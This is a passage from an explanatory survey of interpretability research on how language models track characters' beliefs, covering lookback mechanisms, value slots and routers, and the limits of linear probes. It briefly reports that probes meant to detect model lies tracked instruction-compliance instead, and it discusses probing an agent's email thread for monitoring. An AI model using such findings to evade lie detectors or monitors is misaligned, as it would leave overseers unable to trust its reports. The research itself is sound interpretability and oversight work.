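These experiments replace whole activations, which hold much besides tags. To narrow the search, Prakash and colleagues recorded activations from 500 stories, found the main directions along which they vary, and trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while still changing the answer as predicted. If W is the projection onto those directions, the new activation is

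h_new = W h_c + (I − W) h_o

where h_o comes from the original run, h_c from the other story, and I leaves a vector unchanged. Only the part of the activation that lies along the chosen directions changes. Exchanging this part at the last token had the same effects as exchanging the whole activation.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped only the characters' tags and held the object's tag and the activations at the drinks fixed. The answer changed from "unknown" to a drink, so the model uses a tag for the character to answer questions about what that character believes.

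The whole-activation experiments gave similar results in the 405-billion-parameter Llama and in Qwen. Searching for the smaller sets of directions takes a lot of computation, so the researchers did not do it in these two models.

### What Bob learns from watching Carla

Another version of the story also states that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's. Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. The drink still has Carla's character tag, so the binding lookback for Bob would find nothing. The model needs a way to give Bob access to what Carla knows.

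Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model uses a *visibility lookback*, in which it forms a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and sends another to the question. When the two copies match, attention retrieves information about Carla that the model can use to answer the question about Bob.

They tested this by copying activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, and checking whether the model's answer changed from "unknown" to "coffee". Copying only the activations for the visibility sentence worked from layer 10 to layer 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Neither worked alone between those ranges, but copying both worked from layer 10 onwards. This fits a lookback between layers 24 and 31, since changing only one copy of the tag at those layers means the two copies no longer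 match.

The researchers are less certain what the lookback fetches. Their best guess is Carla's character tag, because blocking the visibility sentence's attention to the earlier sentence about her disrupted the effect. But with only two characters in the story, several kinds of information would produce the same result. Stories with three characters would help distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models could consistently answer questions about visibility in them. The models could handle three-character stories without visibility, and in Qwen the binding and answer lookbacks again explained the results.

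### Nobody in the restaurant is wrong

CausalToM doesn't contain a case like Anna's. Each character fills a different container and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so Bob can know what is in the cup or not know, but he can't be mistaken. The character tag only has to determine whether the answer is a drink or "unknown", and the task never requires the model to distinguish between two characters' views of the same cup.

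Prakash and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments on BigToM, an existing benchmark with true and false beliefs. Copying activations between a true-belief story and a false-belief one switched the model's answer to the other possible state. Again, the visibility sentence mattered in early layers and the question in later ones. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow most of the controlled changes. They also found that the answer pointer lay in quite different directions in the two datasets, although it encoded the same thing. A probe trained on one dataset could therefore miss the pointer in the other.

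### A slot for the value and a switch for the question

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied conflicts between belief and reality, which CausalToM leaves out. In one text, Anna believes the cup is blue, but it is red. The model should complete "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". The two clauses come in random order, so a model that always repeats the last colour gets only half of the answers right.

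The main experiments used versions of Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B that had not been trained to follow instructions. Such models tend to repeat the last colour when given the text alone, so the researchers put a few solved examples, worded differently from the test, before it. The three models then completed 90% to 98% of the belief sentences and 97% to 100% of the reality sentences correctly.

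On their account, the model stores the colour in a *value slot*, a small set of directions in the activation at the colour word. A separate set of directions at the query position, the *router*, determines whether the model reads out the belief or the fact. They found both sets using *distributed alignment search*. This method starts with a few directions, often eight, and adjusts them until exchanging the part of the activation along them changes the answer as intended. The exchange has the same form as the equation above, and the model's weights stay fixed. They then tested the directions on texts not used in the search.

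The text may *assert* the belief that enters the slot, as when it states that Anna believes the cup is blue, or the model may have to *derive* it. In one text of the second kind, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. Directions found with asserted beliefs also controlled derived ones, and directions found with derived beliefs also controlled asserted ones. This transfer scored 0.74 to 0.97 in the models without instruction training, where 0 means no better than random directions and 1 means as good as on the kind of belief used to find the directions. In the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was 0.47 from asserted to derived beliefs and 0.89 from derived to asserted.

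The two sets of directions overlap in only about three of their eight dimensions. Derived beliefs also need an extra step. When Steele and colleagues rewrote the text so that Carol saw Ben instead of Anna, the answer changed in 99% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% in the 14B version and 99.5% in Mistral. When the text asserted the belief directly, adding a sentence about who saw whom changed no answers in Qwen and 5% in Mistral. They interpret the extra step as the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues described. But they changed only the text, so the result shows that derived beliefs depend on who saw whom, but not where the model works them out.

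They next tested whether the slot marks its contents as a belief. They exchanged the directions that control Anna's colour at the colour word in the clause about reality. This changed the answer about reality almost as well as the answer about Anna, with transfer of 0.87 to 0.95 across the three models, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The result held at five different depths in Qwen2.5-7B and when the texts described materials instead of colours. The slot seems to store "blue" in the same way whether it is the colour somebody believes something to be or the actual colour.

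The separation appears instead at the query position. A model normally completes "The cup is" with the fact, "red". The researchers inserted a few directions from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour, such as a green bowl. The model then answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, every time. This is as expected if the directions only select the belief, since directions that carried a colour should have produced "green". Directions from a text about reality changed the answers to questions about Anna from her belief to the fact, also every time.

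The belief router and the reality router are different sets of directions. When the researchers used one in place of the other, it produced at most 0.16 of the effect.

| Model | Slot: transfer between belief and reality | Belief router used for reality | Reality router used for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

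Leakage reached 0.20 in the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B, and the paper's text gives a looser upper bound of 0.28 for the additional Qwen models. All these figures are below 0.30, the threshold the researchers set before they tested Mistral and OLMo-2.

Besides inserting things into the model, the researchers ran an *ablation*, in which they removed the router's directions from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on beliefs and from 100% to 2% on facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 60% to 0% on beliefs and from 77% to 2% on facts. The models tended to give the competing colour instead. Removing eight random directions, or a router from the wrong position, made little difference.

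### A perfect probe at the wrong place

Steele and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the activation at the colour word to tell whether the word came from the clause about Anna's belief or the clause about reality. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the only model they tried, the probe was right every time at every layer from 1 to 28. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

This is consistent with the finding that the slot doesn't mark belief or reality, because the activation at "blue" contains far more than the slot. Attention could have copied "believes" or "in reality" to the colour word in the first layer, which would explain why the probe succeeds so early. The probe can use any such trace, whereas the search for the slot was limited to the directions that determine which colour the model outputs, and those work the same way for beliefs and facts.

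The experiment is a clear case of Chalmers's distinction between information and use. If the researchers had only trained the probe, they might have concluded that the model separates beliefs from facts by labelling the colour word, then tried and failed to control the separation there. If they had only exchanged the slot, they might have concluded that the token held no information about whose colour it was.

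The model may still use the information that the probe decodes. To answer a question about Anna, it has to retrieve "blue" rather than "red" at the last token, and attention can only select the right word if something at the two words distinguishes them. The decoded information could be an address in the sense of the lookback account, in which case it would help the model find the right slot without affecting which colour the slot holds. It could also be a trace of the wording with no further role.

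A researcher could test this by swapping the directions that the probe relies on between "blue" and "red", leaving the colours in place, and checking whether the answers about Anna and about reality also swap. Steele and colleagues think the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback. They say that testing this would require intervening on the queries and keys that attention compares, whereas they intervened on the residual stream.

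A direction can also matter for one purpose and not for another. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B a sorting rule under which blue or green things go to Anna and red or brown things to Ben. Exchanging the directions that control which colour the model names changed the named colour every time but never changed the recipient. Exchanging a different set of directions changed the recipient every time and the named colour in 32% of cases. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where exchanging the directions for naming the colour also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

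Even a successful intervention on a belief probe's directions shows only one way the model uses them. Directions that control the answer to "What does Anna think?" might not control what the model infers from Anna's belief, such as where she will look for the ball.

### Separate heads for beliefs and facts

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar separation in attention heads, using a system of AI agents they built to propose hypotheses about models and run the experiments. In the system's study of beliefs, a prompt might state that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles. The model then has to say either where James thinks it is held or where it is really held. The text doesn't give the true location, New Jersey, so the model has to recall it from training.

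In Pythia-1B, switching off a single head in the fifth layer reduced accuracy on questions about the person's belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on the factual questions was still 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced accuracy on the factual questions from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief questions to 100%. Neither change much harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text, and switching off random heads had little effect. There were similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models, but in larger models the factual answers depended on more heads, including 25 in Pythia-2.8B.

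The experiment shows that reporting a stated belief and recalling a conflicting fact depend on different parts of the model, but it doesn't justify calling those parts "belief heads". Each prompt names one believer and states one location, so a head that copies the stated location would be enough to answer the belief questions. The other three heads might then suppress copying, which would explain why accuracy on the belief questions rose to 100% without them.

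Copying can produce high scores in such tests. Steele and colleagues asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one person believed about another's belief. The model scored 94% when the text mentioned only one colour but 28% when there were two.

### Could the search have created the mechanism?

Distributed alignment search adjusts directions until swapping activation values along them has the effect the experimenter wants. It might therefore succeed by finding a way to steer the model that has nothing to do with how the model normally works.

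Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that this can happen in an extreme form. In general, such a search transforms the activation using what they call an *alignment map*, exchanges part of the result and reverses the transformation. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, one can match any network to any algorithm for the task under fairly mild assumptions, including that activations preserve all information about the input. Such a map can compute the algorithm itself and produce an activation that makes the network output the desired answer.

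The researchers also trained such maps, including on a task in which Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. With complicated maps, language models with random weights behaved as if they followed the proposed algorithm in 100% of tests, although they couldn't do the task at all. The researchers had kept these test pairs out of training, so testing on new examples is not a sufficient safeguard. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in a fully trained model.

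Steele and colleagues cite this objection and reply to it in several ways. They allowed only linear maps that pick out a few perpendicular directions without stretching anything. They also compared every effect with that of random directions. This comparison is necessary because a random direction changed 58% of answers in one experiment in the companion study, so a success rate of 88% there meant much less than it seems to. They also argue that a mere fit wouldn't have produced the pattern of transfers. For example, the belief directions were not trained to control answers about reality.

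How linear maps behave is disputed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for restricting maps to linear ones, noting that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a non-linear representation for a causal variable. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can also link unrelated features and imitate the variable the experimenter is seeking. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The risk was greater with maps that can stretch the activation as well as rotate it. The perpendicular directions used for the slot and router are a more restricted kind, but keeping the map linear does not guarantee that the variable it finds is real.

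The ablation is stronger evidence for the router because it removes directions from ordinary runs without adding material from another text. Accuracy then collapses, so the model must normally depend on something in those directions. The evidence comes from only two models, though, and Qwen2.5-7B got 40% of the belief questions wrong even before the ablation. There is no similar ablation for the value slot.

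The objection applies less to the main experiments of Prakash and colleagues, which replace whole activations and involve no search. Nothing was fitted, so the switch to "beer" at the last token is hard to explain as an artifact of fitting. The weakness of this method is that a whole activation may contain several things that change together.

Steele and colleagues also report a control that failed. Inserting the belief router into a question that already asks about a belief should change nothing, but in Qwen it disrupted some answers. They think the inserted activations were slightly different from the model's normal activations at that point. In Mistral, the insertion preserved 67% of answers, but inserting random directions preserved 63%, so the test was uninformative. The inserted directions may therefore do more than select the belief. The results also come from a few sentence templates.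 With Qwen2.5-7B, only one of five text samples passed the researchers' accuracy checks for both beliefs and facts, whereas all five passed with the 14B model.

### Anna's belief and Ben's belief

Even if Steele and colleagues are right about the router, their main results show only that it separates belief from reality, not that it separates one character's belief from another's. Their main texts contain one believer and one fact, so a router that signalled only "somebody's belief" would produce every result in the table above.

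In the companion paper, Steele and colleagues trained directions to select the colour in one kind of context, such as a hypothetical situation, and then applied them to others, such as beliefs, paintings and past events. Transfer scores averaged 0.71 to 0.89 across three models. Directions that work for so many contexts may indicate only that the question is about something other than present reality. The researchers leave open whether the routers for two such contexts are separate. They did find separate routers for what Alice used to believe and what she believes now, so a router can distinguish more than belief from fact, but this doesn't show that routers can distinguish Alice's beliefs from another character's.

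The character tags in the lookback account are a better candidate for separating Anna from Ben, and Steele and colleagues also treat the believer as part of the lookback's address. Swapping those tags changed what the model said a character believed, but in CausalToM the change was between a drink and "unknown". Both accounts could be right, with the character tag selecting the right person's belief and the router controlling whether the model uses a belief at all. No experiment here tests that combination on two people who disagree about one object.

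In a suitable text, Anna would believe the cup is blue and Ben would believe it is green, but the cup would be red. The experimenter would take the router's directions from a question about Anna's belief in some other text and insert them into "Ben thinks the cup is". If the model still answered "green", the router would carry only the fact that the question is about a belief, and Ben's identity would have to come from somewhere else. If it answered "blue", the router would also carry Anna's identity. In the first case, even a probe that read the router perfectly could not identify whose belief the model was about to report.

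## How can a probe score well without tracking whose belief it reads?

Suppose a probe predicts Anna's belief correctly in 90% of stories it was not trained on. It may be reading the belief that the model attributes to Anna, or something simpler that matched Anna's belief in 90% of the stories. The way the activations record which belief belongs to which character determines which of these a probe can do, and we can work this out using vectors of only a few numbers.

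### Adding up the words

Give each of four words its own place in a list of four numbers:

Anna = (1, 0, 0, 0)

Ben = (0, 1, 0, 0)

box = (0, 0, 1, 0)

basket = (0, 0, 0, 1)

If an activation is just the sum of these vectors, a story in which Anna believes "box" and Ben believes "basket" gives (1, 1, 1, 1). If they exchange beliefs, the sum is still (1, 1, 1, 1). A *swap test* consists of pairs of stories like these, which keep the words but exchange who believes what. Because the two activations are identical, a probe makes the same prediction about Anna for both stories, which is right for one and wrong for the other. It therefore scores exactly 50%, and replacing the linear probe with a large neural network would not improve the score.

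Without the swap, the same probe can score well. If Anna believes "box" in 80% of the stories, a probe that always predicts "box" scores 80%.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a remedy, which is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them:

r = Ax + By

Each vector then goes into its own *slot*. Suppose the first two numbers of an activation hold Anna's place and the last two hold Ben's. The two stories now produce the activations (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and a linear probe can read Anna's belief from the first number alone.

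A linear probe can track whose belief it reads if the model keeps a slot for a named character, such as Anna. But a model can't reserve a slot for every name it might encounter. It could more easily keep one slot for the first character mentioned and one for the second. A probe that reads the first slot would then give Anna's belief only in stories that mention her first.

A model could also have a separate vector for each pair, such as "Anna and box". In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found something like this in CLIP, a model that turns an image or a caption into a single vector. The vector for a scene with a red cube and a blue sphere was close to the sum of one vector for the red cube and one for the blue sphere. When they rebuilt scene vectors from such sums, probes still identified the objects at least 96% of the time.

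If the vector for "red cube" were only "red" plus "cube", swapping two objects' colours would again leave the sum of their vectors unchanged. The probes must therefore rely on whatever an object's vector contains beyond its parts. In CLIP, this extra component varied so irregularly between combinations that a simple network could not predict it from the parts. A belief probe that relied on such vectors might work for Anna and the box but fail for a pair missing from its training stories. When Uselis and colleagues trained small transformers on enough combinations, the models did learn a reusable rule, which multiplied features together instead of only adding them.

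Linear probes sometimes do worse with two objects. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used drawings of two faces with independently chosen features, and a single linear readout could not reliably assign the features to the right face. For position, size and skin colour, probes did as well on an untrained network as on a trained one, so a good score on a feature doesn't necessarily reflect anything the network has learned.

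### A tag is not a name

The experiments on binding suggest that language models mark the two halves of a pair with matching tags. In a minimal version, the tag is +1 for the first character and −1 for the second, and the place named in each character's belief carries that character's tag. A linear probe at the token "box" can easily read the sign of the tag there. The sign shows that the box goes with the first character, but not that the first character is Anna. Wattenberg and Viégas describe such tags as storing information by reference rather than by value.

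To find out whether the box is Anna's, one has to compare the tag at "box" with the tag at "Anna".

| Tag at "Anna" | Tag at "box" | Product | Is the box Anna's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | yes |

A larger probe at "box" doesn't help, because Anna's tag isn't there. Giving a linear probe both activations doesn't help enough either. Call the tags s and t. The probe computes

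us + vt + c

and predicts "yes" if the result is positive. The two "yes" rows require u + v + c and −u − v + c both to be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. The two "no" rows require u − v + c and −u + v + c both to be negative, so 2c must also be negative. No choice of u, v and c satisfies all four rows, which form the pattern that logicians call exclusive-or.

A linear probe can still get three of the four rows right. For example, with u = −1, v = 1 and c = 1, it fails only on the third row. So it can score 75% on balanced stories, well above chance, without matching tags.

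The product st classifies all four rows correctly. It is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each tag when the other is fixed. For full activations x and y, the corresponding probe computes xᵀWy, where the matrix W selects which parts to compare.

Attention computes the same kind of product when it compares a query vector with a key vector. Feng and Steinhardt speculated that some attention heads compare binding tags in this way. Lee and colleagues later found that order of mention is among the dimensions that queries and keys compare.

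*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on images. The probes received the activations for two patches and were trained to predict whether the patches belonged to the same object. The linear probe scored each patch separately and added the scores, while the quadratic probe multiplied the two activations as above. The quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onwards, reaching 90.2% accuracy. Always answering "different objects" would score 72.6%, so the probe removed about two thirds of that baseline's errors. The signal was much weaker in a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, where the best score was 76.3%. A model therefore may or may not learn to support matching, even if its attention heads can compute the necessary product.

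### Reading the order of mention

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe at the word "box" to predict whether Anna believes the object is in the box. Anna believes this in half of the stories and Ben does in the other half, so the labels are balanced. But Anna comes first in 90% of the stories, perhaps because whoever wrote them thinks of her as the main character.

If the activation at "box" contains only the word and its tag, the best available rule is to predict "Anna's" when the tag is "first". This rule is correct only when Anna comes before Ben.

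| Test stories | Share with Anna first | Probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| from the same source as the training stories | 90% | 90% |
| balanced | 50% | 50% |
| Ben always first | 0% | 0% |

Setting aside some of the original stories for testing does not reveal the problem, because Anna comes first in 90% of those too. Balancing the labels does not reveal it either, because the imbalance is in the order of the characters.

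An activation at "box" may also contain traces of Anna's name, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues' lexical mechanism requires. A probe could then score above 90% by reading the name. But training doesn't force the probe to rely on the name alone, and a probe that does has learned to recognise "Anna" and may have no signal to use when the character is called Clara.

Whole networks can also rely on a similar regularity. In one version of the ABA and ABB task in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, each token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role during training, and the researchers reversed the roles at test. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had near-perfect scores on ordinary test items but failed on the reversed ones. Networks with larger vocabularies passed both tests, so a regularity in the data allows a shortcut but doesn't guarantee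 that a network will learn it.

Probes for truth, which aim to detect whether an answer agrees with what the model itself takes to be true, have produced a result close to the bottom row of the table. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), most existing probes at first scored between 0.86 and 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a test that separated truth from compliance with instructions, every existing probe fell below chance except one that was already consistently inverted. A probe that had merely lost the signal would score about 0.5, so these probes were probably tracking compliance, which had usually coincided with truth.

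Researchers can look for such shortcuts by reporting accuracy separately for each order. Steele and colleagues did this for models' answers about stories in which an observer sees only one of two painters. Qwen2.5-3B named the colour the observer should believe in 87% of cases, where guessing between the two colours gets 50%. But its accuracy was 28 percentage points higher when the painter the observer saw came last than when that painter came first, which suggests that the model was partly repeating the last colour. The overall score would not have shown this difference, even though the order was random. Researchers can split a probe's results in the same way without collecting more data.

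### Where the model has done the matching

A linear probe is more likely to work at the query position, because attention there has already computed the product that the probe can't. Prakash and colleagues found with their restaurant stories that, in the later layers, the last token encodes the answer itself, so a probe there only has to identify a word.

However, the model does this matching for the character in the question. Suppose a researcher trains a probe at the last token with questions about Anna and calls it a probe for Anna's belief. If the question is about Ben, the activation at the same position holds "basket", and the probe will predict that Anna believes "basket", because it has learned to read the answer to the question, whoever the question is about.

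If Anna and Ben always disagree, one could infer Anna's belief from a question about Ben by choosing the other place. This requires combining the answer with the identity of the person in the question. That combination is another product of two signals, so it is subject to the same limit as matching tags.

### One box out of seven

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the last token also holds information that nobody asked about. Their texts describe what seven boxes contain and then how the contents change. In one text, Box 1 starts with a peach, someone adds a watch and moves an apple in from Box 0, and the last words are "Box 1 contains the". The model should continue with the peach, the watch and the apple.

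They trained three sets of linear probes on the last token, "the", with one probe in each set for every one of 100 objects:

- The *global* probes predict which of the seven boxes an object is in, or that it is in none.
- The *local* probes predict only whether an object is in the box that the text asks about.
- The *mention* probes predict whether the object appears in the text at all.

Most of the 100 objects are missing from any given text, so a probe that always predicted "absent" would score well. Tang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the objects the text mentions. In CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on this measure, where chance is about 0.12. The local probes reached nearly 0.9, and the mention probes also did well. The last token therefore seemed to encode which objects had been mentioned and what was in the queried box, but not which boxes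 held the other objects. Results for Llama-3.1-70B were similar.

The global probes' score is even less impressive than it looks. Someone who knew what was in the queried box, and guessed at random among the other six boxes for everything else, would be right about two times in seven, or 29%.

But the local probes' score of 0.9 makes them look better than they are, too. Tang and colleagues compare it with a chance level of 0.5, but an object can be in at most one of seven boxes. If the texts ask about each box equally often, a probe that always predicts "not in this box" is therefore right at least 86% of the time. *Recall* and *precision* are more informative. Recall is the share of the objects in the box that the probes find, and precision is the share of the objects they place in the box that are really there.

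| Token the probes read in CodeLlama-13B | Accuracy on mentioned objects | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| box number in each change, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| box number in the final question | 77% | 36% | 9% |
| last token, "the" | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The probes in the top and bottom rows have almost the same accuracy, but only the ones at the last token are good at finding what is in the box. The top row is also evidence against the idea that the model updates a record of each box as the text goes along, because the box number at the end of "Put the watch into Box 1" would be a natural place to keep that record.

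However, the models were not very good at the task in this setting. CodeLlama-13B named the exact contents less than 30% of the time even when the box wasn't empty, and Llama-3.1-70B did so between 26% and 56% of the time, depending on the number of changes. A model that solved the task reliably might store more about the other boxes. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed information stored nonlinearly.

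If belief stories work the same way, a probe on the last token of a question about Anna will recover little about Ben's beliefs. A single reading at the end of an agent's email thread would therefore not cover everyone in it, but someone monitoring the thread could add a question about each person in turn and probe the last token each time.

### A good reading at an idle token

Tang and colleagues also studied how models handle removal, as in "Remove the jar from Box 2". They trained probes to classify each combination of object and box as absent, present or removed. For the object and box named in a phrase, the probes were accurate at the object token and more accurate at the box-number token. A researcher who chose the best-scoring token would therefore have concluded that the model records the jar's removal from Box 2 at the token "2".

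Erasing the information the probe relied on brought the jar back into the model's answer when it was erased from the activation at the object token in early layers, but not when it was erased at the box-number token. The model was using a signal that meant roughly "the jar is gone" but did not include where the jar had been.

That is enough in the original texts because each object is in only one box. To distinguish the two readings, Tang and colleagues wrote texts in which the hat is in Box 3 and someone removes "the hat" from Box 0. The hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B omitted it 84% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 49% of the time. Erasing the mark at the object restored the hat in about 60% of these failures.

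The best-scoring probe read a relation between an object and a box, while the model relied on a cruder fact about the object. A false-belief story requires tracking removal in the finer way, because Ben believes the ball has left the box but Anna doesn't. Tang and colleagues' texts have no characters, so it remains open whether models handle false-belief stories in the same crude way.

### What a failed probe rules out

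The measure of binding information that Huang and colleagues introduced helps to separate what an activation lacks from what a probe misses. Let O stand for who goes with what, F for the list of people and places in the story, and Z for the activation. The binding information in Z is

I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. For the sum (1, 1, 1, 1), both terms on the right are one bit, so the binding information is zero. A probe only processes Z, and processing cannot add information about the story, which is why even a large network fails the swap test on such activations.

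In a related result, Huang and colleagues prove that the activations of one layer, taken together, never contain more binding information than those of the layer before. A single token can still gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens. If a probe finds nothing at "box", the pairing may still be available at "Anna", at the last token, or only from several tokens together.

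The information may also be at "box" in a form that the probe can't use. A probe's average loss, as usually measured, is the uncertainty that would remain with the best possible probabilities, plus a penalty for the difference between those and the probe's own. Either part can make the loss high. In Huang and colleagues' experiment with coloured shapes, the linear probe recovered almost none of the binding information from the summary vector. A quadratic probe, which can multiply the vector's numbers with each other, recovered 37.9% from it. A deep network with far more parameters recovered only slightly more, so most of what the linear probe missed was in the form of products.

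The information a tag carries also depends on the set of stories. In the order-of-mention example, the tag at "box" carries 0.53 bits about whether the box is Anna's when she comes first in 90% of the stories, and none when the order is balanced. When Ben always comes first, it carries a full bit. The probe from the first set scores 0% on these stories, but reversing its predictions would make them all correct. A researcher who retrained the probe on each set would get 90%, 50% and 100%, and might conclude that the model represents Anna's belief best in the last set, even though the model could be doing the same thing in all three.

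### Which change exposes which shortcut

In the original story, Anna appears first and is also the one who leaves. Swapping her name with Ben's would change both, so a failure on the new story would not show which one the probe had relied on. Each change below alters one of the things the probe may be reading.

| What the probe may be reading | Change to the story or question | What Anna believes | What the probe predicts |
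|---|---|---|---|
| Role: the belief of whoever leaves | Anna watches Ben put the ball in the box and leave, then moves it to the basket. | basket | box |
| Order of mention: the belief of the first character | Ben watches Anna put the ball in the box and leave, then moves it to the basket. | box | basket |
| Name: a trace of the word "Anna" | The story stays the same, but Anna is now called Clara. | box (as Clara) | nothing reliable |
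| Queried answer: whatever the model is about to say | The story stays the same, but the question is about Ben. | box | basket |

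## What have probes for characters' beliefs shown so far?

Much of the evidence that a probe can read a character's belief comes from one experimental design. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) introduced it, using stories in which one protagonist either sees a change or misses it. Later researchers have varied the models, the prompts and the medium but kept this kind of story.

### Noor and the oat milk

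Zhu and colleagues took their stories from BigToM, a benchmark that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues built in 2023 by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's cappuccino. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

The researchers added a statement to the end of each story, either that the pitcher contains almond milk or that it contains oat milk. They gave the text to Mistral-7B-Instruct without a question or instructions and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. Each text had an oracle label for whether the statement is true and a protagonist label for whether Noor believes it. For each label, they trained a separate linear probe on each of the model's 1,024 heads.

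Many heads outside the first few layers predicted the oracle label well. For the protagonist label, most heads did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy on stories held out from training. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 random splits of the stories, the best of these heads averaged 78.3%. They also trained probes to predict both labels at once, choosing among four combinations.

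| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Best head | When the protagonist saw the change | When the protagonist missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whether the statement is true | 50% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| whether the protagonist believes it | 50% | 78.3% | 80.7% | 76.2% |
| both at once | 25% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 75.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the model represents its own belief and, in fewer places, the protagonist's. The result for the model's own belief has a simpler explanation. The change happens in all of these stories, so the true statement always names the newer state, and a probe could score well even if the activations only recorded whether the statement fits the latest event.

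### Three cases out of four

The protagonist label is harder to predict because it depends on two things at once.

| Does Noor see the swap? | What the statement says is in the pitcher | Is it true? | Does Noor believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | almond milk | yes | yes |
| yes | oat milk | no | no |
| no | almond milk | yes | no |
| no | oat milk | no | yes |

Noor believes the statement when it is true and she saw the swap, or when it is false and she didn't. This is the same exclusive-or pattern as matching two binding tags, so a linear probe given only "true" and "saw the swap" gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75% on balanced stories. Training wouldn't normally reach even 75%. Logistic regression, the method used here, would give both features a weight of zero and guess, because each case that favours a positive weight is balanced by one that favours a negative weight.

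Zhu and colleagues tested their best heads against a baseline of 75%, rather than the 50% expected from guessing. They don't connect the 75% figure with this limit, but it makes the test more informative than it may seem. The best head exceeded the baseline by only 3.3 percentage points. This margin was statistically significant, but the calculation treats 100 splits of the same stories as independent samples, so it understates the uncertainty about new stories.

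A probe that got only three of the four cases right would score 100% on one of the two kinds of story and 50% on the other. The best head scored 81% and 76%, and these figures varied little between splits. So its output probably contains a feature, though a noisy one, that combines what is true with what the protagonist saw.

The four-way probes provide no extra evidence that the activations contain a combined feature. Such a probe scores each of the four combinations and picks the highest. It can score "false, and Noor missed the swap" by adding the evidence for each part, and likewise for the other three, so it could get all four cases right without a combined feature. Zhu and colleagues also tried probes with a hidden layer, which were more accurate overall, but these probes can combine the two features themselves.

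### Combinations that nobody needs

Language models encode many combinations that seem to have no use. So even if some heads contain the combined feature, it may not represent Noor's belief, although the combination is exactly what defines her belief in these stories.

In one experiment, LLaMA-2-13B was given statements about where cities are, some of them negated, with "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. A linear probe at the final full stop could identify almost perfectly which statements had exactly one of two features, Alice as the speaker or the word "not", even though there is no apparent reason for the model to combine them. The same is true of other arbitrary pairs of features in this model. The effect may not occur in every model. Probes on another model identified two such features with over 90% accuracy but their combination with at most 75%, the score a probe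 would get by classifying three of the four possible cases correctly.

Interference between features may be the cause. Some of the attention heads that register "not" may also register "Alice". If they register "not" less strongly when "Alice" is present, the activation for "not" will differ slightly between the two speakers, and a probe can detect the difference. The combined feature would then be a by-product of how the model stores the two simple ones.

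BigToM's stories contain the same kinds of features. When the protagonist misses the change, the story's last sentence usually contains "not", as in Noor does not see the swap or Cheng does not notice the power outage. The protagonist label therefore largely matches a combination of whether the statement names the newer state and whether the last sentence contains "not". If models linearly encode such combinations of unrelated features, finding one here is weak evidence that the model is representing a belief. The evidence would be stronger if the model also used this combination to answer questions about Noor.

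### Steering towards a belief

To find out whether the model uses what the probes read, Zhu and colleagues *steered* it, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations as it produces an answer. They chose the heads with the most accurate probes, 16 of them in Mistral, and changed each head's output x to

x + ασθ

where θ is a direction taken from the probe, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. They then asked multiple-choice questions such as whether Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk or almond milk. The table shows the share of correct answers for Mistral and for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model answered correctly in both versions.

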